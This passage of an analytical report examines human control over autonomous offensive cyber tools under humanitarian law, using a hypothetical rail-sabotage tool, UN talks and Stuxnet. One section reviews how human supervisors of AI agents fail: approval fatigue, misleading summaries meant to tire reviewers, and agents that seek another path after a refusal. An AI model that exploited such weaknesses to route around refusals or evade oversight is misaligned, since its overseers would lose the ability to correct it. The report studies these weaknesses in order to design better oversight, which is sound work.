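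Criminal law may be unsuitable for the rail case, where the most likely fault is poor staff work that damages two computers. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces. These usually don't require proof of criminal intent. If an inquiry found that the staff never contacted the software's vendor, the armed forces could change the procedure before the next release.

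### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Even a careful commander's information goes out of date. Suppose that analysts identify all twelve matching machines on the day of release and know which are lawful targets. Suppose also that each machine has a 2% chance per day of changing status, perhaps because the army gives a computer to a hospital or takes one over from the freight company. The chance that a given machine has kept its status for 30 days is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. On average, five to six of the twelve machines will therefore have changed status at least once.

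| Days since the last check | Chance that a machine's status has changed | Expected number out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 60 | 70% | 8.4 |

The 2% rate is an illustration. For a computer in a guarded army depot, the rate might be 0.1% a day, so about 3% of such machines would change in a month. The calculation also counts machines that change and then change back, so somewhat fewer than five or six might have the wrong status on day 30.

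The calculation assumes that changes are independent from one day to the next and from one machine to another. Independence between machines does not affect the average number that change, but it does affect how far the actual number may be from that average. If all twelve machines always changed together, for instance because the army handed its whole supply system to a civilian agency, there would be a 55% chance that none had changed and a 45% chance that all had. A commander who expected to be wrong about five or six machines could then be wrong about all twelve.

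During a missile's ten-minute flight, by contrast, the same rate gives only about a one in 7,000 chance that a target's status changes.

For a slower tool, an assessor should count from the last check of the targets, which may be well before release. If the intelligence was 30 days old when the operator released the tool, and the tool then ran for another 30 days, the 60-day row applies. According to the Tallinn Manual's commentary on the delay before release, if an operator is monitoring the target network while the attackers wait for approval, the commander must hear about any material change as soon as possible.

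The assessor should also ask whether the commander planned for the information to go out of date. A reasonable commander could predict at release that several of the twelve computers would change within a month, even though nobody could have predicted that one particular army computer would go to a hospital on day 17. The commander could therefore limit the tool's running time. At 2% a day, an expiry date four days after the last check would keep the expected number of changes below one.

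If the commander wants the effect in a month, it is usually better to wait, check the targets again and then release the tool. This will not work if the tool needs the whole month to reach the army's computers. In that case, what the commander knew on release day is weak justification for running the payload on day 30, and the tool needs some way to check its targets again when it reaches them.

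## Control at each step of spread and at the payload

The most demanding way to check a target on arrival is to have a person do it. On the strictest view of control, a tool makes a new choice of target each time it enters a new system, which a human must be able to approve or stop. A milder version requires this only before each payload. Both versions build on Roff and Moyes's rule that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

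The case for this view starts from the fact that when the rail tool reaches its 3,000th machine, no person has thought about that machine. The commander's judgment about matching computers as a group can be reasonable and still be wrong about this one. Evidence about that computer, such as the owner's name on a software license, may become available only when the tool arrives. A person who looked at it then would know something that the general, the developers and the commander did not know when the tool was released.

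### Real-time control as a general rule

Marta Stroppa, a researcher in international law at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Italy, defends a related position in a 2026 *International Review of the Red Cross* article on states' due diligence. Due diligence is a standard of care that obliges a state to make its best efforts to prevent a harm, but not to guarantee that it never occurs.

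Stroppa finds this standard in four duties under IHL. States must ensure respect for the law, which includes training their operators, restraining companies and civilian hackers under their jurisdiction, and watching how other states use the tools supplied to them. They must review new weapons and take precautions when they attack. They must protect their own civilians from enemy attacks, for example by separating military networks from civilian ones as far as they can. In the rail case, this last duty falls on the enemy state.

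Real-time control falls under the precautions in attack. Stroppa holds that people should generally keep some control while a tool is engaging its targets. Encoded constraints help but will rarely be enough, because most networks serve both civilians and armed forces, and AI makes tools harder to predict. Stroppa allows a narrow exception, but the rail tool does not meet most of the conditions for it.

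| Condition for doing without real-time control | The rail tool |
|---|---|
| People validated the target beforehand, and technical data identify it easily | Fails: staff validated a description, not twelve machines |
| The target has no connection to civilian infrastructure | Fails: the tool can also reach a freight company |
| The surroundings are static, and people can rule out harm to civilians with certainty | Fails: firms buy and remove the software while the tool runs |
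| The tool is predictable, reliable and explainable | Probably meets it, since the tool follows fixed rules |
| Expected civilian damage does not exceed the expected military advantage | May meet it: two freight computers against ten army ones |
| The tool suspends or aborts the attack in case of doubt | Fails: the payload runs whenever the features match |

The demand for certainty is stricter than the usual legal standard, which is based on what a reasonable commander could expect. It also makes the condition about civilian damage almost redundant, since an attacker who has ruled out all harm to civilians has no civilian damage to weigh.

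Outside the exception, the degree of control depends on the tool and the situation. In a planned attack on validated targets, a person must be able to check a doubtful target, update the proportionality assessment, and suspend or cancel the attack. Tools that rely on AI need continuous oversight because their behavior may change as they learn. Stroppa's strictest requirement is that a person keep control at all times of unplanned responses, such as a defensive tool striking back at an intruder.

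Even so, Stroppa's general rule is weaker than the strictest view, because it requires a person who can step in, not approval of every payload. In practice the difference may be small. The rail tool cannot tell when a match is doubtful, so a supervisor would have to check all twelve to find the doubtful ones.

Stroppa treats real-time control as part of due diligence only when it would effectively reduce the risk of harm. This leaves a gap inside a closed network, where nobody can reach the tool and a commander might conclude that the duty no longer applies. It seems better to conclude that the commander needs another tool or another plan, because someone chose to use a tool that nobody could supervise there.

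Stroppa had already called for "context-specific" human control in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (2023). Under that proposal, people would set the intensity of any force and decide when and how to respond in self-defense. In wartime, their control would matter most in complex surroundings, and its degree would depend on humanitarian and military considerations. The paper did not specify when a tool could run unsupervised. The 2026 article still considers context but makes real-time control the default, so a commander has to justify doing without it.

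In the 2023 paper, Stroppa also raised two moral objections that would remain even if every target were lawful: that letting a computer decide to kill undermines the dignity of the people killed, and that commanders may shift moral responsibility onto the machine. The first objection has little force when the target is a freight computer, but the second applies equally to the rail commander.

### Margulies on speed

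Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, worries instead that people are too slow. In network defense, a few seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage. If one state launches an all-out cyber attack on another's power grid, Margulies argues, the victim may have no time to investigate, so its software should be able to respond at once. If the victim instead finds malicious emails addressed to power-plant staff, it has time to warn them and search the network, and immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

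Margulies places human precautions before and after a cyber tool takes effect, rather than at that moment. People would map the adversary's network and test their own defenses beforehand, and repair damage and review the tool's performance afterwards. A state that took these precautions when responding to an attack or another breach of international law would receive a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference if its response modestly exceeded the harm it had suffered.

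Stroppa therefore demands the most human control over unplanned responses, where Margulies thinks people have the least time to exercise it. Both views have merit, because a sudden attack leaves people with little time and poor information. Stroppa warns in a 2023 paper that attackers can disguise where an operation comes from, so an automatic counterstrike may hit an uninvolved state. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja sees a risk of escalation if the legal and factual assessments are wrong.

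It would be sensible to let software immediately block an intrusion in the defender's own network but have a person decide whether to strike back at someone else's. If an attack on the grid left no time for that decision, people would have to choose the possible counter-targets beforehand and keep checking them. The general in the rail operation planned it and chose when to start, so the need for speed is a weak reason to skip a review there.

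### Speed, volume and lost contact

Others apply the argument about speed to offense. Just Security's *Is it Possible to Ban Autonomous Weapons in Cyberwar?* expects automated defenses to push attackers toward autonomous tools, because attackers who wait for human decisions will struggle against defenses that don't. It quotes the computer security researcher Dorothy Denning, who considers keeping humans in the loop "at every step" neither practical nor desirable. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" against an adversary who acts without it.

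Denning objects to human involvement at *every* step. In the same passage, which is about defensive software, people decide what the software should recognize and may also decide the final response. A similar arrangement for the rail tool would automate the spread and leave the payload to a person. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also argues that attackers may not gain much from automation. It makes their operations more efficient but not necessarily more effective, because offense depends on creativity and deception. If so, an attacker who pauses for a review may give up less than one would expect from the argument about speed.

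The speed of an operation can still excuse a missing check. Klaudia Klonowska's report on a workshop of legal and technical experts, *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), notes that a faster tempo leaves fewer feasible precautions, so relying on an AI system's output without further verification may sometimes be reasonable. This excuse should carry less weight for an attacker who chose the tempo than for a defender whose enemy imposed it.

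Volume is a better objection to human approval than speed, but it applies mainly to approving every infection. Reviewing 5,000 infections at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, while reviewing 12 payloads at 10 minutes each would take 2 hours.

The two hours of review may be spread over several weeks, so the armed forces would need someone on call throughout. If all twelve matches arrived together, the last would wait about two hours for approval, which hardly matters if the aim is to slow supplies for a week. The delay would matter more if the twelve computers had to fail at the same moment. The reviewer could then approve them one by one and have the tool hold every payload until a set time, though the first approvals would be going out of date while the reviewer worked through the rest.

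A network with no outside connection is a harder problem because a tool inside it cannot receive a reply to a request for approval. The developers can make the tool wait, which leaves the army's computers running, or let it proceed by default without human approval. Waiting is safer for civilians, but it could defeat the operation if most of the army's machines are in closed networks.

Commanders could require the tool to get approval wherever it had a connection and let it run without approval only in closed networks that analysts had already confirmed as military. Confirmation would be necessary because civilian factories and power plants also isolate some of their systems. These rules would have helped the freight company if its machines were on an ordinary office network.

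Reporting back can also expose the operation, because the enemy may notice the messages, remove the tool and work out who sent it. This is a real military disadvantage, but its size depends on how often the tool reports, and twelve requests expose the operation far less than 5,000. It also matters that silence benefits the attacker, while the freight company bears the damage from a mistake that a report might have revealed.

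### How well people supervise machines

A person who has time, a connection and the power to refuse may still approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. Most of the recent evidence comes from programmers who supervise AI coding agents, which may ask for permission many times in one session.

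Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also tested whether people would block dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software website, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during the session.

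At 30 seconds per infection, a reviewer of the rail tool would finish the 50th request after 25 minutes, with 99% of the requests still to review. A reviewer of payload requests would have fewer than 50 to review in total. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's test to the two freight computers, assuming each has the same, independent chance of being caught.

| Who checks | Chance of catching one civilian system | Chance of sparing at least one of the two | Chance of sparing both |
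|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Person, whole test | 13.6% | 25% | 1.8% |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 31% | 2.9% |
| Automated classifier | 89% | 99% | 79% |

These are illustrations, because judging a command is a different task from identifying a target, and an officer deciding whether to damage a computer may take more care than a programmer who wants to finish a job. The two freight computers are not really independent either, because a reviewer will probably spare both or neither, depending on whether they recognize the company. The classifier's 89% may not hold for identifying targets, and a filter can also reach a high catch rate by blocking too much, including attacks on army computers.

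Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The difference still suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones, which favors reviewing payloads over infections.

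Reviewers may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people completing programming tasks with an AI agent and found that how vigilant they felt differed from how vigilant they were. In earlier research for the same paper, 12 participants were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a reviewer's statement, even a sincere one, that they checked every target properly.

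Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies on how people check an agent's work. When shown a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A similar display could make payload review worse if it raised reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

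Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper adds that agents, by design, look for another path after a refusal. If the rail tool were an AI agent, a reviewer's refusal of a payload on one freight computer would also have to cover the company's other machine and any other way of stopping its software.

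An enemy could exploit all this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. An army that knew about the rail tool could set up hundreds of decoy computers matching the tool's target description, so that the reviewer faced hundreds of requests instead of twelve.

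According to the same document, experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, which suggests that people can learn to supervise selectively. This works only if they have time to interrupt, and the rail payload may finish before anyone reacts.

Armed forces can also test their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. In the rail case, staff could add invented civilian computers to the list of matches and replace or rest a reviewer who approved them. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. For example, an officer whose promotion depends on disabling ten army computers should not decide whether a matched computer is civilian.

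Poor supervision is a reason to design human review well and give reviewers less to do, because people can still catch a model's mistakes. Margulies describes a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk, and so as not needing urgent treatment, because such patients had done well in the past. They had done well only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers discovered the error by comparing the model's outputs with its inputs. A reviewer could spot a comparable mistake in the rail tool, but only by examining the evidence behind a match.

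### Whether spread needs the same approval as the payload

Spread causes little expected harm on any one machine, but it determines who is exposed if something else goes wrong. If a fault made the payload run on every computer it reached, a tool that had spread to 50 machines would damage all 50, and the rail tool would damage 5,000. Owners also have to find and remove the copies, perhaps long after the war. Stroppa argued in a 2023 paper that a tool becomes less acceptable the more it can copy itself and spread without human control.

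These are good reasons to control spread, but having a person approve each infection would be a poor way to do it. Someone who sees one harmless copy at a time will find little reason to refuse, even as the total grows from 50 to 5,000. A person needs to see and limit the whole pattern of spread, because that is what creates the exposure.

Requiring approval before the tool enters each new network would make more sense. Suppose the 5,000 machines belong to 20 networks. At 10 minutes each, a person could review all 20 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. One refusal to let the tool into the freight company's network would protect both of its matching machines and keep the tool off all its others. A person reviewing payloads would see the company's machines only after the tool was inside the network, and would have to recognize the company twice, once for each matching machine.

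This depends on the tool detecting where one network ends and another begins, which it may not be able to do if several firms rent space on the same servers. A cap on the number of copies could serve as a fallback. For example, the tool would stop spreading at 500 machines until a person had looked at where it had gone and allowed it to continue.

A person should approve each use of the payload wherever a connection exists, because the payload is expected to do harm, runs only a few times, and may have effects that cannot be undone. The case for individual approval is weaker if the payload only freezes software for an hour and then restores it automatically, but even an hour could be too long if the computer coordinates blood deliveries.

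### What the reviewer would need to know

The features that triggered the match are the same on the two freight computers as on the army's, so a reviewer who sees only those features will have no reason to treat any of the twelve differently. The review would then take two hours without sparing the freight computers.

Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy write in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that cyber targets are often servers, networks or addresses with no clear visual or physical link to their users or function. One system may serve civilians and soldiers at the same time, and its role can change. They find that people generally remain involved in planning, but that the quality of oversight declines in selecting targets, carrying out the operation and monitoring it.

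The rail reviewer would need to know who owns each computer and who uses it. A software license or an organization's name in the settings might reveal this, but the enemy could have put a false name there. Stroppa wants operators to supplement technical data, where possible, with intelligence from outside cyberspace. A list of the vendor's customers would be especially useful if the staff obtained it before release. With it, the reviewer might need ten minutes rather than days to identify the freight company.

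The reviewer would also need to know what the computer is used for. A freight company that schedules army shipments might be a lawful target, and the reviewer could not tell this from its name alone. In the rail case, the freight company's computers are assumed to be civilian, but a real reviewer would have to find out whose goods they handle.

The request should describe the payload's likely effect in plain terms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent take every action without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A payload reviewer who reads "disable scheduling service" faces the same problem. The reviewer could better weigh the harm against the military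 gain if the request read "stops deliveries to four hospitals for about three days."

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that may eventually let software recognize systems with special protection under IHL, such as those of a hospital. An ordinary freight company does not have this special protection, so the absence of an emblem would not show that its computers were military.

Code can block the payload when the owner's name is clearly civilian. A person is more useful when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when the licensee is an unknown firm that could be a real business or an army front. Some of these cases will remain unclear after ten minutes. Stroppa's condition that a tool should abort when in doubt suggests that the reviewer should then refuse to allow the payload, even though this would spare some army computers. If the reviewer could confirm only seven of the ten targets,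 the general would lose the other three. The commander should therefore decide before release whether the operation would still be worth its risks with seven.

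## Control spread over the whole life of the tool

A reviewer can refuse doubtful payloads only if others, from the developers to the general, have already done their jobs. Some governments and scholars conclude from this kind of dependence that no single decision point is enough. They see human control as the sum of the safeguards people apply from a tool's design to its use.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, quote the United Kingdom's 2018 assurance that the operation of its weapons "will always be under human control". In 2019 the country told the UN experts on autonomous weapons that this control is the cumulative result of safeguards throughout a weapon's life. The experts' guiding principles, adopted the same year, also allow people to interact with a weapon at various stages of its life.

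In the rail case, an assessor taking this view would give some credit for the general's ban on hitting civilian freight, some for the target description, and more for the legal review, the checks before release and any expiry date. None of these has to be perfect, because one may catch what another misses.

### Developers, commanders and operators

An article in Just Security summarizes a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* that develops this view in detail. Developers embed human judgment in a weapon when they select its training data and design its displays. Commanders do so when they limit where, against what and for how long it may operate. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and terminate its attacks, but in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. The article therefore recommends using the earlier stages to make up for operators' limitations.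 It also recommends that states specify who makes each judgment and when.

In a closed network, the rail operator can do none of these things after release. An assessor who looked only at the operator would miss the people who chose a tool with no connection.

In a Modern War Institute article, Trabucco criticizes the focus on operators by examining the elements of Article 36's original standard. The law already requires attackers to have adequate information. Requiring a person to start each attack gives up much of the advantage of autonomy. Accountability matters but comes after the attack, and Trabucco argues that control is meaningful only if it affects how the system behaves.

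That last requirement helps sort safeguards. A cap on the number of payloads changes which computers the rail tool damages. A rule that the commander must sign a form changes this only if the commander might refuse.

Trabucco also shows how decisions at one stage influence those at another. An operator may respond differently to a display that gives a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to one that emphasizes the 5% probability that it is not. The display's designer has then influenced a decision that appears to be the operator's alone. This supports examining every stage, but Trabucco expressly declines to say that all the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

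### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed in 2018 two conditions that must hold across the whole chain, whoever does the work. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to both the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, its effects must be traceable to at least one person in the chain who can understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

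One way to check tracking is to imagine a change in the facts. Suppose the enemy army gives one of its ten computers to a hospital, which leaves the supply software installed. The general now has a strong reason to spare that computer, but the tool doesn't track this reason. It would still damage the computer because it checks for the software, not the owner. If the developers had added a check for the owner's name, the tool would track the reason, at least when the hospital changed the name on the license.

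A tool can fail the tracking condition even if every payload runs on an army computer because no civilian firm happens to use the software. It fails because it would have damaged a civilian firm's computers if one had used the software. Tracking also doesn't require anyone to watch the tool, so a tool in a closed network can pass.

The condition is less helpful when people disagree about which reasons matter. A ruthless general might be willing to damage two freight computers to disable ten army ones, and the rail tool would track that general's reasons quite well. An assessor therefore needs a separate standard, such as IHL, to decide which reasons count.

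Tracing addresses a different problem: no single person may have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Suppose secrecy rules keep the developers from learning where the rail tool will be used and the commander from learning how it recognizes a target. The developers understand the tool but cannot foresee its effects on the freight company, and the commander accepts responsibility for the attack without being able to understand the tool. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though people made decisions at every stage.

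The tracing condition is otherwise fairly easy to meet, because being in a position to understand is enough. A commander who could have telephoned the developers but never did would probably qualify. Tracing is therefore more useful for identifying someone to blame than for showing that anyone steered the tool, so control has to be shown mostly through tracking.

### Three roles for human control

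Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the premise that human control should act as a fail-safe against breaches of IHL, help make people accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives, physical integrity and property. Because they include property, the freight company's computers matter under their account even if nobody is hurt.

The rail commander's signed order helps with accountability but provides no fail-safe once the tool is in a closed network. An expiry date is a partial fail-safe, since it prevents late damage but not a wrong match on the first day. The commander decided about everything that fits the target description but not about the freight company in particular, so whether a moral agent decided what happened to its computers depends on how specific the decision must be.

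Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that training and design matter, but they think the last interaction between a person and a weapon before it delivers force matters most. They criticize a Dutch proposal under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack, because planners cannot judge targets that turn up later. They would instead adjust the required level of control to the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's behavior, using five levels adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

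| Level of control | When they might accept it | A matching version of the rail tool |
|---|---|---|
| L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack | By default | An operator places the payload by hand on a known army computer |
| L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default | The tool sends back a list, and an operator picks from it |
| L3: a program selects a target and a person must approve | For targets mapped in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are present | The tool pauses at each match until an operator approves |
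| L4: a person supervises and can abort | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them | The payload runs unless an operator stops it |
| L5: a program attacks without further human involvement | Never | The tool as its developers built it |

The tool is at L5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would not consider it under meaningful human control, however good the earlier safeguards were. Making it wait for approval would move it to L3, but that might not be enough, because nobody mapped its targets in advance or ruled out civilian objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat learning, loitering and swarming as reasons for more control, so a version that lay dormant for two months would face a stricter standard.

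The refusal to apply one formula to every weapon is sensible, but the absolute ban on L5 is harder to defend for a tool that analysts have confined to ten army computers in a mapped network. The planners have already chosen every target in that case, so a further approval might add little unless the facts had changed.

### When safeguards add up to less than they seem

Adding up safeguards makes it easy for everyone to blame someone else. The rail developers can say they followed the general's aim, the legal reviewer can say the clearance covered only the army's network, and the commander can say the tool had passed its review. The operator can say an order required the action, and the general can say damage to civilian freight was prohibited. All five statements may be true even though two freight computers were broken. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect people to defend themselves this way,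 citing their limited roles and the system's unpredictability. Trabucco calls the underlying difficulty the "many hands problem".

Weak safeguards can also look strong in combination. Suppose the rail operation has five safeguards, each with a 30% chance of revealing that the freight company uses the software. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But all five might depend on the same intelligence report, which wrongly identifies the army as the only user. If they all succeed or fail together as a result, the chance is still only 30%.

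People may also take less care when they know that others are checking. If each safeguard's chance of success fell to 5%, five independent safeguards would catch the problem about 23% of the time, less often than one careful check with a 30% chance of success.

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest how to assess a set of safeguards. It is useful to combine safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a customer list from the vendor, a check of the owner's name in the code, and a limit on which networks the tool may enter. Any of these could spare the freight company even if the intelligence report was wrong. A thorough test of the tool's expiry date would not, because it does not help identify civilian computers. An assessor should therefore count only safeguards that could have prevented the particular harm.

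### The last informed point

One possible fix is to consider every stage of the tool's life without adding up the control exercised at each one. An assessor would examine each judgment the law requires at the last point where a human had both the information to make it and the power to act on it. This test is this report's own synthesis, and none of the writers discussed here proposes it.

"Information" has to include what a person would have learned through feasible checks. Otherwise, a commander could escape assessment by asking no questions. "Power" means a real ability to change the result, such as by refusing to hand over the tool, delaying its release or blocking a payload. Under these definitions, the last informed point depends on the facts of each operation.

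| Facts | Judgment | Last informed point |
|---|---|---|
| The staff could get the vendor's customer list before release | Whether the matching computers are military | The commander's order to release the tool |
| A developer hides the civilian customers, and feasible checks by others would not find them | Whether the matching computers are military | The developer's handover of the tool |
| The tool pauses and shows who owns and uses each computer | Whether a particular computer is military | The reviewer's decision before each payload |
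| The tool pauses but shows only the features that matched | Whether a particular computer is military | The commander's order, if checks before release could have settled the question |
| Only the general knows that a ceasefire is near | Whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm | The general's last chance to stop the release |

The table also shows why having a person present isn't enough. In the fourth row, the reviewer can refuse but has no useful information. Staff can also have useful information but be unable to act on it, as when they learn on day 20 that a hospital now uses one of the computers, but the tool is in a closed network. The last informed point for deciding whether to cancel was before the tool went out of reach. Nobody knew about the hospital then, but the commander could foresee that some computers might change hands.

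That example shows a weakness in the test. A commander could make the last informed point earlier by choosing a tool that cannot report or receive commands. The choice of such a tool therefore needs its own assessment, as part of the duty to choose means that minimize civilian harm. The commander should have to explain why it was not feasible to use a tool that people could stop, and how the operation allowed for information that would arrive too late to act on.

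Sometimes nobody knows enough at any decision point to judge the full harm. The developers may know that the payload destroys a component, and the commander may know that one of the target computers coordinates ambulances, but secrecy may have prevented them from telling each other. The right conclusion is then that nobody controlled this aspect of the operation. Adding the developers' knowledge to the commander's would wrongly suggest that somebody was able to judge the full harm. A commander who knows that secrecy prevents this exchange has good reason not to release the tool.

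The test makes it harder to shift blame because each judgment has a definite place. It also prevents a strong safeguard of one kind from compensating for the lack of another kind. For example, an excellent legal review would not make up for a failure to check who is using the software this month.

It doesn't settle legal responsibility, however. The developer in the second row had the last informed chance to protect the freight company but may not be someone who "plans or decides upon" an attack under Article 57. A careless target description is still the developer's mistake, even if the commander could have discovered the problem before release. Assessors must also avoid hindsight, since a reasonable commander would not necessarily have found a warning on page 400 of an old file.

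### What states have agreed

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have moved toward the cumulative view. In December 2025 the expert group provisionally agreed on a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), under which states should ensure human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. Its measures include limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and legal review of significant modifications. Under the draft, a weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance through machine learning in the field, without human intervention.

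The draft also requires timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself. If the draft covered the rail tool, an expiry date could therefore take the place of an operator able to send a stop command. A separate provision prohibits using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This provision would probably rule out letting the tool spread into networks that no analyst had examined, even if it had an expiry date.

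The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later presented it to diplomats preparing for the November conference, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described measures for various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Because the phrase attaches it only to "judgment", someone could argue that automatic limits alone supply the "control", although people would still have to supply the judgment.

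Austria complained at the same session that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore better evidence of the direction of the talks than of the exact terms states finally accepted. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged that the final report fell short of the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

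States still disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye said before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and others could therefore block a treaty mandate in November, even though campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST.

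### Whether software alone is covered

Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A weapon that can kill is covered even if forces use it only to destroy objects. If the rail tool could also make trains collide, its developers could not avoid the description by saying they had built it only to delay supplies.

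They might still argue that software is not the kind of weapon the convention covers. The December draft describes a combination of weapons and technological components and never mentions cyber operations. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual on these weapons by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) among the events of the March 2026 session. The manual's scenarios cover only air, land and sea. None of this expressly excludes a deadly cyber tool, but diplomats evidently had physical weapons in mind. The ordinary rail tool falls outside the description in any case, because it cannot kill.

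In den Bosch's explanation would be useful for cyber tools even if the text does not cover them. It distinguishes a specific group of targets that people have chosen from a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. Ten army computers listed by analysts would be a specific group. "Any computer with these features" is a class, so writing that description does not remove the system's autonomy.

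The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, explicitly excludes cyber tools. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the United States repeated in a submission to the UN experts, covers systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The rail tool would fit that definition if it counted as a weapon system. But the original directive of November 2012 did not apply to autonomous cyber systems, and the revision of January 25, 2023, the version Sari (2026) cites, kept the exclusion for "cyberspace capabilities".

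American cyber tools are still subject to IHL and legal review, but the exclusion exempts them from the directive's additional requirements, which include approval by senior officials before certain autonomous weapons are developed and again before they are fielded. The directive might require both approvals for an autonomous drone that bombed the army's supply depot, but it would require neither for a cyber tool that disabled the depot's computers.

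This difference seems to have no principled basis. Vignard's 2017 UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, reports that people familiar with the directive's development called the exclusion pragmatic, because dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy that the Pentagon urgently needed for robotic weapons. These people are unnamed, and their explanation concerns the 2012 text, so it may not explain why officials kept the exclusion in 2023. Still, it does not support the idea that cyber tools need less human judgment than drones.

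States have discussed cyber operations and international security at the UN since 1998, in a separate forum from the talks on autonomous weapons. Vignard found that the cyber forum's expert groups had not discussed meaningful human control or the legal review of new weapons. The two sets of talks had almost no contact, and different officials usually followed them, often from different parts of the same foreign ministry. The cyber groups also met behind closed doors with 15 to 25 states, while the autonomous weapons talks admitted campaigners and outside experts. The idea of meaningful human control came from one such campaign, so the exclusion of campaigners may help explain why the cyber groups did not discuss it.

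That finding covers the groups that met up to 2017. A later cyber group acknowledged in 2021 that IHL applies in armed conflict and called for further study of how and when its principles apply to states' use of digital technology. In July 2025, a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent forum for these talks. States could use it to discuss who must judge a cyber tool's targets, and when, without first deciding whether the tool is a lethal weapon.

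## Four operations judged at each decision point

The rail case is easy to judge because its facts are invented and complete. For a real operation, an assessor has to work from accounts by anonymous officials, redacted files and the malware itself. In one of the four operations below, people carried out every step by hand, and in another, nobody could call the software back once it was running. To apply the last-informed-point test to each, an assessor has to determine who had both the information to make a judgment and the power to act on it.

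### Stuxnet

Liivoja and Väljataga consider Stuxnet arguably the first highly autonomous weapon. The public knows a lot about how it was authorized, but nearly all of that information comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reports that Barack Obama ordered increasingly sophisticated attacks on the computers running Iran's main enrichment facilities from his first months in office. Popular Science's *Obama Ordered Stuxnet Virus, Part of Organized Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which summarizes the same reporting, adds that George W. Bush's administration had started the program in 2006 under the code name Olympic Games. Haataja notes that Israel reportedly helped develop the worm. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged it.

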